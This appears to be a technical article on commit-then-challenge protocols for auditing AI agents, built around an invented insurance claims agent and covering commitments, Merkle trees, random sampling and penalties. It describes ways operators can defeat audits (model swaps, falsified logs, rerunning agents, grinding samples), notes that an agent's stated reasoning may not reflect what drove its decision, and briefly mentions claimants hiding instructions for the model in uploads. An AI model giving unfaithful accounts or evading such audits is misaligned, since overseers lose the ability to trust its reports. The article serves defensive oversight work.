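# Commit-then-challenge protocols for holding AI agents to their stated reasoning

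## The problem, the parties and the moves of the protocol

A commit-then-challenge protocol checks an AI system's decisions after the system has made them. The company that runs the system first fixes its account of those decisions, which may cover the model it uses, the rule the model should follow, what happened in a particular run, or the reasons the system gave. An auditor chooses what to test only after that, so the company cannot adjust its account to suit the test. The idea comes from cryptography, and researchers now apply it to AI agents, which take actions such as approving payments as well as answering questions.

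### Accounts that can change afterwards

Suppose a bank turns down a loan and the applicant asks why. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this an adversarial context because the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. The bank expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to pick one that is hard to contest. It might cite the applicant's low income, or say that another 10,000 euros a year would have changed the outcome, and different explanation methods can point to different factors for the same decision. The paper is about models that score applicants from tables of data, but the incentive carries over to language models, which can produce a fluent justification for almost any outcome.

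Courts faced this problem long before AI. In the US, an administrator that denies a claim under an employee benefit plan must give specific reasons in writing. Judge Paez (2022) of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Collier v. Lincoln Life Assurance Company of Boston* that a court reviewing the denial may consider only the reasons the administrator gave at the time. The insurer in that case had waited until trial to argue that the claimant was not credible. The Ninth Circuit's *Roggenkamp v. Morgan Stanley Medical Plan* (2026), a non-precedential ruling, applied the rule to a refusal to cover spinal surgery. The denial letters cited only an internal guideline, but the trial court upheld the refusal under a definition in the plan itself. The appeals court called this a "post-hoc rationalization" and sent the claim back for a new evaluation. The law therefore holds some decision-makers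 to the reasons they first gave, but it has no comparable way to find out whether those reasons actually led to the decision.

Records can change too. In 2024 CBS News' *After the Hurricane* reported allegations that insurers had used altered damage reports to cut payments after Hurricane Ian. Insurance Journal's *Florida’s Heritage Stock Price Drops After ’60 Minutes’ Report on Adjusters* (2024) reported one adjuster's claim that 44 of the 46 estimates he handled had been changed. The chief executive of one insurer, Heritage, denied any fraud. In Coverager's *Heritage Insurance vs. 60 Minutes* he described revision as a regular process and said that, in a sample of 10,000 claims, the company had revised 42% downward and 26% upward. A copy of each estimate, fixed on the day the adjuster filed it, would show what the adjuster wrote, but not whether a later revision was honest.

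### Models, agents and their logs

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections in a neural network. Training sets these numbers, often many billions of them. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During inference, which is the use of the model after training, a computer runs a prompt through the weights to produce the output one token at a time. The computer usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

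Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not fully record how the model reached its answer, because a model can also work through several steps in its internal activations without writing them down. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the faithfulness of the chain of thought among the field's critical questions.

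An agent is a model plus software, called scaffolding or a harness, that lets it act by connecting it to tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment system. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and puts the result into the model's next prompt, and this repeats until the task is done.

The harness also writes the log, so anyone who relies on the log must trust the harness. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A framework can add a seal, a checksum over the log that exposes later edits. To test whether a seal also exposes falsification by the harness itself, they made one harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never produced in 14 others, and the seal verified in all 28 runs.

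Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. The same team changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Human annotators, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

### The claims agent and the people around it

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. An insurer uses an agent for small household claims and declares this rule: the agent approves a claim if the policy is active, the policy covers the loss, and the cost is under a $500 cap, and otherwise refers the claim to a person. The agent can look up policies, read documents that customers upload, and issue an approval or a referral.

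Real systems are close to this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system that the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for spoiled food claims of up to 500 Australian dollars. Separate agents check the coverage, the weather and the signs of fraud, another calculates the payout, and an audit agent writes a summary for the human who decides whether to pay. That human depends on the summary being accurate. Some routine claims are handled without a human. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. Allianz and the AI developer Anthropic have also announced joint work on systems that log every decision, rationale and data source. Such a log is useful for an audit, but logging alone doesn't stop the insurer from changing it.

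The example has four parties. The insurer is the operator, and the agent works on its behalf. The claimant wants the money. The auditor might be a regulator or an outside examiner acting for claimants.

The operator has the most obvious reasons to cheat, because it pays for every run of the model and every claim it approves. It could apply a lower cap than it declared, rewrite an unfavorable log, or secretly swap the model for a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that advertises a model with 405 billion weights but serves one with 70 billion, or serves a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. These providers sell access to models, so an insurer that rents its model could have a swap made on it as well as make one itself.

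Catching a swap from the outside is hard, particularly when the provider swaps the model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) models a dishonest provider that answers each request with the substitute at some fixed probability. When that probability is small, the provider still saves money and most answers are genuine. An auditor who sees only text also has to allow for honest differences in how providers run the same model. Whether a quantized version counts as a substitution depends on what the provider declared, which is a good reason to require an exact declaration.

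The agent's account can also be unintentionally wrong. Its stated reasoning might cite the policy wording when the claimant's postcode tipped the decision. The operator may not know this, so the audit is useful even to an honest insurer.

Claimants can also cheat, by inflating a loss, forging an invoice, or hiding instructions to the model in an uploaded document. The insurer therefore has a fair reason to keep its fraud checks secret. It may also want to protect its model, which may have cost a lot. The auditor might leak whatever it sees, including other customers' files. For these reasons the insurer can't just publish everything in advance, and the protocol needs cryptography.

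### One denied claim

A claimant asks for $420 to replace a carpet after a pipe leaked. The policy is active and the cost is under the cap, but the agent refers the claim to a person. Its stated reasoning is that the policy covers only sudden leaks and the plumber's invoice describes a slow one, so the policy does not cover the loss. A claims handler reads this, agrees and denies the claim. The claimant insists that the pipe burst overnight.

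The first move is to commit. A commitment is a short string that fixes data without revealing it. At the start of the month, before any of these claims arrived, the insurer sent the auditor one commitment to the model's weights and another to the written rule, including the prompt that conveys it to the model. When the agent finished with the carpet claim, and before anyone complained, the insurer sent two more, one to the log of that run and one to the stated reasoning. The auditor now holds four strings but has not seen the model or the claimant's file.

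The auditor makes its challenge at the end of the month. It draws a random sample of claims and adds the carpet claim because of the complaint. It asks the insurer to reveal the log and the reasoning for each claim, and to show that the declared model produced the outputs in the log. It might also ask for a rerun of the carpet claim with a different postcode. By the time the insurer learns which claims the auditor has picked, it can no longer change their records.

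The insurer then responds by opening its commitments, which means handing over the data so that the auditor can check it against the strings. To show that the declared model ran, the insurer can let the auditor repeat the computation, supply a signed report from hardware that attests which program it executed, or send a cryptographic proof. If it sends a proof, the insurer is the prover and the auditor is the verifier, and the proof's soundness means that the auditor will accept a false claim only with a small, stated probability.

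If the insurer has changed the reason from "slow leak" to "unpaid premium", the new text will not match the string. If a smaller model handled the claim, the insurer should be unable to show that the declared one produced those outputs. If the insurer says it has lost the file, the auditor has to count that as a failure, because otherwise the insurer could avoid failing any challenge by saying the same. The claimant may still be right about the pipe even if everything matches, because the audit does not test whether the stated reason is true.

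### Four things to commit to

The four commitments in the carpet case serve different purposes, and a proposal that relies on one of them should not get credit for what the others do.

One commitment to the weights covers every claim the model handles, since the weights don't change between claims. It fixes which model the operator declared, but the response has to show that this model handled the carpet claim. The commitment also doesn't stop the operator from changing the prompt.

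The written rule is short enough for a person to read, and committing to it in advance stops the insurer from adding a $300 cap after the fact. But a language model does not execute a rule the way an ordinary program does. It receives the rule as text, and its weights determine the output, so an insurer can commit to a good rule and run a model that follows it only nine times in ten. The declared procedure therefore consists of the weights, the rule, the prompt and the surrounding program.

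The run log belongs to a single claim and contains the inputs, model calls, tool calls and actions. Once the operator commits to the log, its contents are fixed. The commitment does not guarantee the accuracy of what the harness wrote beforehand, as the 28 false logs with valid seals show.

The stated reasoning may be part of the same file, but it should have its own commitment because it serves the same function as the denial letter in the benefits cases. Once the insurer has committed to "slow leak", it has to defend the denial on that ground. The commitment does not establish whether the slow leak influenced the agent's output.

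### A family of proposals

"Commit-then-challenge" describes a family of proposals rather than a standard protocol. The proposals share the order of the moves but differ in what the operator commits to, who issues the challenge and what counts as an adequate response. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), for example, the deployer writes down an agent's goals and prohibitions at the start of a task. A separate program signs a receipt for each tool call, and small monitoring models check the receipts. When an action looks suspicious, they challenge the agent to explain it, and the system signs and stores the answer. The receipts give a fairly reliable record of what the agent did, but the explanation comes after the action and in response to suspicion, as in the case of the bank and the loan applicant.

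Other work supplies parts of the protocol. *AI Identity* (2026) covers tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation for agents, and notes that no single standard for audit formats is widely adopted. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that intercepting each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record of it adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to answer. They also distinguish accountability, the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, from auditability, the system property that makes this possible. Commit-then-challenge is a means to auditability. Demand for auditability is growing, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it, along with traceable identity, among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

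### Five questions about one decision

Cryptographers have mostly worked on proving that a computation ran correctly, while the person who made the carpet claim mostly wants to know why it failed and whether it should have. The difference between these aims is the main difficulty of the subject, and it is easier to examine as separate questions about the carpet claim.

1. Was it the declared model? The insurer might have sent this claim to a cheaper one.
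2. Did the model run correctly? Even with the right weights, the insurer could have altered the prompt, left out the plumber's invoice or changed the output.
3. Did the stated reasons produce the decision? This is the question of faithfulness. If the agent would have approved the same claim from a different postcode, "slow leak" is at best part of the story.
4. Do the stated reasons support the decision? This is the question of validity. The agent may really have relied on the invoice and still have misread it, or misread the policy.
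5. Is the procedure itself acceptable? An insurer could commit to a rule that refers every claim from a poor neighbourhood, follow it to the letter and report its reasons truthfully. It would pass every check above, and the rule would still be unfair.

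## Commitment: what it binds and what it leaves open

The four strings that the insurer sent the auditor in the carpet case must hide the data and commit the insurer to it. These properties, called hiding and binding, have exact definitions.

### Hiding and binding

Cryptographers write a commitment scheme as a function, com = Commit(m; r), where m is the message, such as the text of a rule, and r is a random value. The committer picks r, keeps it secret, and sends com to the verifier. To open the commitment, the committer reveals m and r. The verifier then recomputes Commit(m; r) and checks that it equals com.

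The scheme is binding if nobody with realistic computing power can find two different messages m and m′, with random values r and r′, such that Commit(m; r) = Commit(m′; r′), except with negligible probability. The committer can choose all four values, so the definition covers an insurer that prepares two versions of a rule in advance and plans to open whichever suits it.

A commitment scheme is hiding if no adversary with realistic computing power can win the following game with probability noticeably above 1/2. The adversary names two messages of equal length. Someone else picks one by a fair coin toss, commits to it with a fresh r, and shows the adversary the resulting string. The adversary wins by correctly guessing which message was picked. The test is demanding because the adversary already knows that the message is one of two.

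No commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power. If a commitment string hides its message perfectly, every possible message must match the string for some random value r, so a committer with unlimited power could find an r that opens it to a different message. The designer has to choose which property will depend on a problem being too hard to solve.

### A commitment to the claims rule

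The simplest scheme uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a US government standard, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is one sentence or all the weights of a large model. The commitment is com = SHA-256(r ‖ m), where m is the data being committed to, r is 256 random bits, and ‖ joins the two.

Suppose the insurer keeps its $500 cap secret so that contractors don't price their invoices just below it, but publishes a hash of the rule without r. A contractor who knows roughly how such rules are written can list 50 likely wordings, combine each with every whole-dollar cap up to $10,000, and hash all 500,000 candidates. An ordinary laptop can do this in about a second, and if one of the wordings is right, the matching hash reveals the cap. If the hash included r, the contractor would also have to guess 256 random bits.

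Long messages can be guessable too. If the insurer uses a model whose weights anyone can download, a competitor can hash the public files and learn which model it is. The insurer also needs a new r for every commitment. Many referrals will have the same stated reasoning, and with a shared r they would produce identical strings. Opening one would also reveal the r that protects the rest.

### Many records under one string

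An insurer that handles thousands of claims can use a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, to avoid publishing a separate string for each claim. Hashing the whole month's records together would also avoid this, but the insurer would then have to reveal all of them to open one.

With eight claims, the insurer hashes each record with its own random value to get eight leaves, L1 to L8. It then hashes the leaves in pairs to get four nodes, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes those two to get the root. That takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 hashes, and the insurer publishes only the root.

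If the carpet claim is record 5, the insurer opens it by revealing the record, its random value r5 and three other hashes: L6, N78 (the node above leaves 7 and 8) and N14 (the node above leaves 1 to 4). The auditor computes four hashes:

```
L5   = H(r5 ‖ record 5)
N56  = H(L5 ‖ L6)
N58  = H(N56 ‖ N78)
root = H(N14 ‖ N58)
```

If the last result equals the published root, record 5 is the one the insurer committed to. The three extra hashes total 96 bytes. With 1,048,576 records, the insurer would send 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes, and the auditor would compute 21. The auditor also sees L6, the hash of another customer's record, so every leaf needs its own random value.

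The root fixes the records in the tree, but the insurer could have left out a claim altogether.

### Procedural regularity and the visa lottery

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed commitments as a way to hold automated decisions about people to account. They wanted a government agency or a company to be able to show that it had decided every case under one announced set of rules, without publishing the rules or anyone's data. They call this condition procedural regularity and break it into four assurances:

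- The decision-maker used the same policy for every decision.
- It fully specified and recorded the policy before it knew who the particular subjects would be.
- An overseer can reproduce each decision from the policy and the inputs.
- No interested party controls any random inputs.

To provide these, the decision-maker publishes separate commitments to the policy, the inputs of each case, and the outcome. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed policy, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome. Outsiders can confirm that the policy stayed the same by checking that its commitment has not changed, and a court can still order the decision-maker to open all the commitments. The proof can also show that the decision has a given property, for example that the result would be the same if the subject's gender were reversed.

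Their main case is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The department ranks applicants from each country in random order and takes winners from the top. It first announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants suspect that the lottery favors people whom the US government likes, and winners may face reprisals at home as supposed collaborators. Publishing the software would not show whether the draw was fair, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could repeat the draw, and publishing the list of applicants would expose them.

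Under the proposed redesign, the department would publish a commitment to its software long before the draw. It would also publish commitments to all the applications, then prove in zero knowledge that this software and these applications produced the announced ranking. The random numbers would come from a source the department doesn't control, such as a public ceremony. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the department could still add fake applicants and give any visa they won to someone of its choosing. Preventing this would take methods from verifiable voting.

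Procedural regularity is a limited goal because, as the paper notes, a consistently applied policy can still be bad. The visa lottery is also an easy case, since a statute fixes its policy and its software is an ordinary program. The claims agent is harder because its declared procedure includes billions of weights and the random choices the agent makes as it writes.

### Committing to a retrieval system

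The claims agent also looks up policy wording, so an insurer could change the agent's decisions by changing the documents it searches. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) sets out a privacy audit for systems that, like this one, retrieve documents and put them into a model's prompt. The provider adds random noise to its search scores so that users can't work out which documents an index contains, and it has to show that it added the noise.

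Before the audit window opens, the provider publishes commitments to:

- the search model, the prompt template and the general layout of the data
- the contents of each customer's index
- a random seed of at least 256 bits, from which it will compute all the noise
- the privacy policy, including its numerical limits and the dates of the window

It also starts an empty ledger, an append-only Merkle tree. During the window, it adds a record of each query and a proof that it followed the committed procedure.

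The provider proves in zero knowledge that the noise came from the committed seed, and never reveals the seed itself. Anyone who had the seed could subtract the noise and recover the exact scores, which would destroy the privacy that the audit is meant to certify. Burnat estimates that each proof would take about nine seconds to produce for an index of 100,000 documents, and eight milliseconds to check.

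### Ways around a binding commitment

An operator can cheat without breaking the binding property. Suppose the insurer sends 32 random bytes in place of a commitment to the carpet log. A genuine commitment also looks random, so the auditor notices nothing until the insurer fails to open it. Even then, the auditor can't tell whether the commitment was fake or the insurer is refusing to open a genuine one. Kroll and colleagues note that the auditor knows the committer misbehaved but not how, and they suggest penalizing the committer and assuming that the missing file was damaging. US courts can already presume this when a party loses electronic evidence with intent to deprive the other side of it.

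The penalty for a missing file has to be at least as large as the penalty for what the file could reveal. If a wrongful denial costs the insurer $5,000 and a missing file costs $500, the insurer saves money by losing any file that would show a wrongful denial. Honest companies also lose files, so they should back up each record together with its random value r, since the record can't open the commitment without it. Requiring a zero-knowledge proof with each commitment, showing that the string opens to a properly formatted record, would immediately reveal an insurer that had submitted random bytes instead.

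An insurer could also send a regulator a commitment to the $500 cap and a consumer group a commitment to a $300 cap, and later show each a valid opening. Or it could commit to ten rules and open only the best-looking one. Binding ties each string to one message but doesn't limit how many strings an operator creates. The remedy is to publish a single commitment per period in a place everyone can see. Kroll and colleagues suggest a newspaper or the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, which also gives the commitment a reliable date. The date shows that the data existed by then, but not that a log went unedited in the hour before.

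Publishing in a newspaper is too slow for records that arrive all day. In Burnat's design, the provider gives the customer a signed receipt for each query, and the receipt includes the ledger's root at that moment. If the provider later shows the auditor a ledger without that query, the receipt exposes the omission. The same method would reveal a claim left out of the insurer's tree. It works only if at least one honest customer hands over receipts, and it can expose only the omissions those receipts cover.

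Committing to a vague rule constrains nothing, because a rule like "Approve claims where this is reasonable in the circumstances" fits any decision. The insurer can instead write the rule as a program that returns exactly one answer for any claim. That works for the cap and for whether the policy is active, but less well for whether a leak counts as sudden. Kroll, in a talk also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, observes that laws are often ambiguous because a precise version would be politically and practically infeasible, and people settle the meaning afterwards in disputes. Insurance policies have the same problem. The insurer could leave such questions to the model and commit to the weights, prompt and seed. The procedure would then give one answer per claim, but nobody could learn what "sudden" means in it by reading the weights.

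The last trick exploits randomness. Suppose the agent would refer the carpet claim in 30% of runs and approve it in the rest. The insurer can rerun the agent until it refers the claim, then commit to that run's log. The chance of at least one referral in k runs is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 83% for five runs and 97% for ten. The log comes from a real run of the declared model, with the declared rule and the real inputs, so a proof of correct computation would pass.

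To prevent this, the insurer must not control the random choices. A program can compute all of a model's random choices from one short seed, and the insurer and the auditor can choose that seed together:

1. At the start of the month, the insurer commits to a secret random value s₁.
2. When the claim arrives, the insurer commits to its inputs.
3. The auditor, or a public source of random numbers, supplies s₂.
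4. The insurer runs the agent once, with the seed H(s₁ ‖ s₂ ‖ claim number).

The insurer must commit to s₁ and the inputs before it sees s₂. Otherwise it could keep changing s₁, or make trivial changes to the prompt such as adding a blank line, until it got a referral. The auditor can't steer the result either, because s₁ stays hidden until the auditor has supplied s₂. If the insurer dislikes the result and refuses to open s₁, the auditor treats this like any other refusal.

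The claim number prevents a subtler form of shopping that Kroll and colleagues describe. If all cases drew from one sequence of random numbers, the decision-maker could compute the sequence in advance and reorder the cases to get the results it wanted. Burnat's provider picks its seed alone, but the risk is smaller because it commits to the seed before seeing the queries. However, the noise for each query also depends on a timestamp, so a provider that sets the timestamps could in principle try several.

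### What binding rests on

A hash commitment is binding on the assumption that the hash function is collision resistant, meaning that finding two different inputs with the same hash takes too much work to be feasible. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. The general attack is to hash many inputs and look for any two that match. For an n-bit hash this takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, far fewer than 2^n, because each new hash can match any of the earlier ones. For SHA-256 that is 2^128 attempts, which would take a machine computing 10^18 hashes a second about ten trillion years.

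Shortening the hash is therefore dangerous. If an audit portal stored only the first 64 bits, the insurer could try different values of r with a $500 rule and a $300 rule until the stored bits for the two rules matched. This would take a few billion attempts, which is easy on ordinary hardware. Hiding requires the further assumption that the hash of a message joined to a random r reveals nothing useful about the message.

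Other schemes rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given g and g^x in a suitable number system. The Pedersen commitment is com = g^m × h^r, where g and h are fixed public values. Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their messages, so an insurer could prove its total payouts without revealing any single payment.

A toy version shows how the insurer could change its cap after committing to it. Let g = 2 and h = 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. To commit to a $500 cap, written as m = 5, the insurer picks r = 4 and computes 2^5 × 3^4 = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16. But 2^3 × 3^7 = 17,496 also leaves 16, so the insurer can open the same commitment as a $300 cap by claiming that r was 7. It can find this second opening because the numbers are small enough to work out that 2^8 leaves a remainder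 of 3, which makes h equal to g^8. In a real system, nobody should be able to find that exponent. The hiding property holds even if someone does, because every m from 0 to 10 has some r that gives 16, so nobody can learn anything about the cap from 16 alone.

Real systems mostly use elliptic curves, and the best general attack on them has long been slow. *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*, from cryptography.consulting, estimates that the attack takes about 2^128 operations for P-256, a common 256-bit curve, and 2^192 for the larger P-384.

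### The discoveries of 2026

AI systems found several results in 2026 that could bear on these assumptions. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) concerns an older system for encryption and signatures. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but hash and Pedersen commitments don't, so these weaknesses don't affect them. An operator that signs its receipts with 1024-bit RSA keys should replace them.

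Collision resistance never followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis held that the worst-case time to solve a satisfiability problem is exponential. A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The hypothesis did not imply that SHA-256 collisions are hard to find, because it concerned the hardest formulas as they grow without limit, and SHA-256 is one function of fixed size. An attacker can write the search for a SHA-256 collision as a formula of this kind, but the formula would have well under a billion variables. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables.

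The security of elliptic curves is in more doubt. kjfriedo reports in the Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that researchers in Bochum built on the refutation. Their algorithm finds discrete logarithms on a b-bit curve in expected time 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), which grows more slowly than the running time of any earlier general method. The constant in the O is unknown. If it were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a 256-bit curve would be about 152, making the new attack slower than the old one, whose exponent is 128. The formula therefore doesn't show that P-256 is weak, and nobody has publicly recovered a key this way.

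In early December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Its announcement, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), refers to undisclosed "recent discoveries" that frontier AI companies had reported to the government. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384 and for RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. UK officials confirmed there was a discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

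Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports a rumor that an attack on an N-bit elliptic curve now takes about 2^(N/3) operations, down from 2^(N/2). For a 256-bit curve, that would be about 2^85 operations, which Cook roughly estimates would cost $100 million, with a range from $10 million to $1 billion. Attacking P-384 would take about 2^128 operations, as many as people used to expect for P-256.

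If the rumor is true, Pedersen commitments on 256-bit curves would still hide the committed values perfectly, but they would lose their value as evidence because the committer could open them to anything. No insurer would spend $100 million to win a single dispute over a $420 carpet. However, an attacker who finds the exponent linking g and h can reuse it for every commitment made with that pair, so the attack might pay if a whole industry shared one pair. An attacker who broke the curve behind a provider's signing key could also forge its receipts. Many zero-knowledge proof systems depend on elliptic curves too.

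None of these results gives a faster way to find SHA-256 collisions. The part of the NSA's advisory that Garrett (2026) quotes in *What do we do with keys?* tells operators to check their key exchange, signatures and certificates, so the absence of hash functions is not evidence that they are safe. Still, based on what is public, a hash is the better choice for committing to the insurer's rule, logs and stated reasoning. Curve-based commitments make sense only where the insurer needs their arithmetic.

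Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. For commitments, changing is fairly simple if the operator does it before an attack on the old scheme becomes practical. The operator puts its old commitments, along with the data and random values that open them, into a new Merkle tree built with a stronger hash function, and publishes the root.

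## Challenge: why it must come after the commitment, and how much it catches

Commitments stop the insurer from changing its records, but the auditor must still check whether they are honest, and checking all of them would cost too much. The auditor therefore issues challenges, such as an order to open claim 4,817 or to run the committed model on a new case. The auditor must choose each challenge after the commitment, and the operator must not be able to predict it.

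### Choosing the sample

Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month and the auditor has time to check 300. If the auditor names the 300 before the insurer commits to the month's logs, the insurer can correct only those logs.

Choosing what to check after the commitment doesn't help if the choice is predictable. If the auditor always checks the 300 largest claims, the insurer can safely falsify the small ones. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a scheme for checking a language model's computation layer by layer, notes that under a fixed rule the verifier checks each layer with probability 1 or 0, and a prover that knows the rule will cheat where the probability is 0. It proposes that the verifier sometimes check the layers that matter most and sometimes a random set, and decide which only after the prover has published its commitment. The claims auditor could similarly use 100 of its checks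 on large or disputed claims and draw the other 200 at random from the whole month. Every claim would then have at least a 2% chance of being checked.

If the auditor draws the sample in private, outsiders have to trust that it didn't warn the insurer or pick easy cases. Public randomness removes the need for this trust. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for auditing companies that train AI models for others, derives its sample from a hash of the trainer's commitments joined to a public random value that appears only after the trainer has posted them. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm the sample. *VeriLLM* (2025) also draws its sample after all the commitments are in, and it makes its checks indistinguishable from live requests to the computers running the model.

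The public random value is essential because if the sample depended only on a hash of the insurer's own Merkle root, the insurer could compute the sample before publishing anything. It could falsify 100 of the 10,000 records and check which 300 the hash selects. If any false record were among them, it could change the random value r on one record to get a new root and a new sample. A sample misses all 100 false records about 5% of the time, so the insurer would need about 20 attempts, each requiring around 15 new hashes.

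Cryptographers call this grinding. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tried it on their own system, which proves randomly chosen parts of a model's computation. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with the small model GPT-2. They also point out that outside randomness fails if the operator can register several commitments and pick one after the random value appears, choose which day's random value applies, or get a new draw by restarting an audit. Publishing a single commitment per period prevents the first, and the auditor can prevent the others by fixing the source and time of one random value in advance.

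### What random checks catch

Let p be the fraction of records that are false. One random check finds a false record with probability p and misses with probability 1 − p. If the auditor makes k independent checks, they all miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

```
chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If 1% of the records are false (p = 1%) and the auditor checks 300 records (k = 300), the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the audit catches the insurer about 95% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so at the same 1% rate, 300 checks work about as well for ten million claims as for 10,000.

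If each check has a small chance p of catching the cheating, a 95% chance of detection takes roughly 3/p checks. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this in *IMMACULATE* to companies that sell access to language models. In their example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor's test detects only 1% of the cheated answers. Each audit therefore has a 0.1% chance of success, and about 3,000 audits are enough, which is few for a service that may answer billions of requests a day. However, their threat model assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. If it cheated on 0.1%, the auditor would need about 300,000 audits with the same test.

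Random checks are poor at finding rare falsehoods. If one record in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it, and the auditor would have to check 9,500 records to reach 95%. An insurer that falsified only the carpet log would usually go undetected. The same is true within a single long task, where one invented tool result in 10,000 steps can decide the outcome and a random sample of the steps will probably miss it.

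This is a good reason to add disputed claims to the sample, as the auditor did with the carpet claim. But people complain only about falsehoods that hurt them. A customer who received an inflated payment with an employee's help will keep quiet, so the auditor still needs the random checks. Some cryptographic proofs encode a computation so that a single wrong step affects most of the places the verifier might look, but errors in raw records don't spread this way.

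The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose the auditor picks one of the month's 20 working days at random and checks all 500 claims from that day. If the insurer put all 100 of its false records on a single day, the audit has a 5% chance of finding them. An audit of 500 claims drawn at random from the whole month would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

Lim and Yong warn against a similar mistake, counting requests that share a random draw as separate audits. In their largest test, the verifier samples 3 of 161 parts of a model's computation, which gives it a 1.9% chance of catching one wrong part. It would take 37 independent audits to reach a 50% chance and 160 to reach 95%. Their system can pack twelve requests into one proof to save money, but all twelve share one random draw, so they count as one audit.

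### How large the penalty must be

An audit that misses most cheating can still deter it if the penalty is large enough. Let q be the share of cases the auditor checks, d the chance that a check on a falsified case detects the cheating, F the penalty, and G the gain from falsifying one case. The expected penalty is q × d × F, so cheating doesn't pay when:

```
q × d × F > G
```

With q = 2% and d = 95%, the penalty F must be about 53 times the gain. To deter the insurer from wrongly refusing the $420 carpet claim, the penalty would have to exceed $22,000. More frequent checks reduce the penalty needed. *TAO* (2025), a system for disputing the outputs of neural networks, gives an example in which challengers and auditors together examine 5% of results and miss 0.1% of the cheating they examine. They therefore catch 4.995% of all cheating, so a penalty of about 20 times the gain would be enough.

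Systematic cheating is much easier to deter than a single falsehood. Suppose the insurer falsifies 100 of its 10,000 claims and the auditor checks 200 at random. The auditor has about an 85% chance of catching at least one. If one detection leads to a penalty for the whole scheme, a penalty of only about 1.2 times the total gain is enough to deter it. Random audits are therefore better suited to stopping a company from secretly lowering its cap than to protecting a single claimant.

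The value of d depends on the test. If the auditor can only read the logs, it may do no better than the best AI reader in the *Hearsay* experiments, which flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of clean ones. An honest insurer would have to pay for the false alarms, so in Su and colleagues' version of the condition, deterrence depends on how much more often cheaters fail than honest operators do. In the claims example, F must exceed G / (q × (d − f)), where f is the rate of false alarms. At the AI reader's rates, F must exceed about $48,000 for a $420 claim. An honest insurer facing 200 checks a month would fail about ten of them and pay nearly half a million dollars a month. Penalties this large are reasonable only if honest records almost never fail the test.

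Some services collect the penalty from a deposit. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that uses both lightweight random audits, which carry no penalty, and formal challenges, which can cost the operator part of its deposit. The audits have F = 0, so by this arithmetic they deter cheating only if a bad result is likely to lead to a formal challenge.

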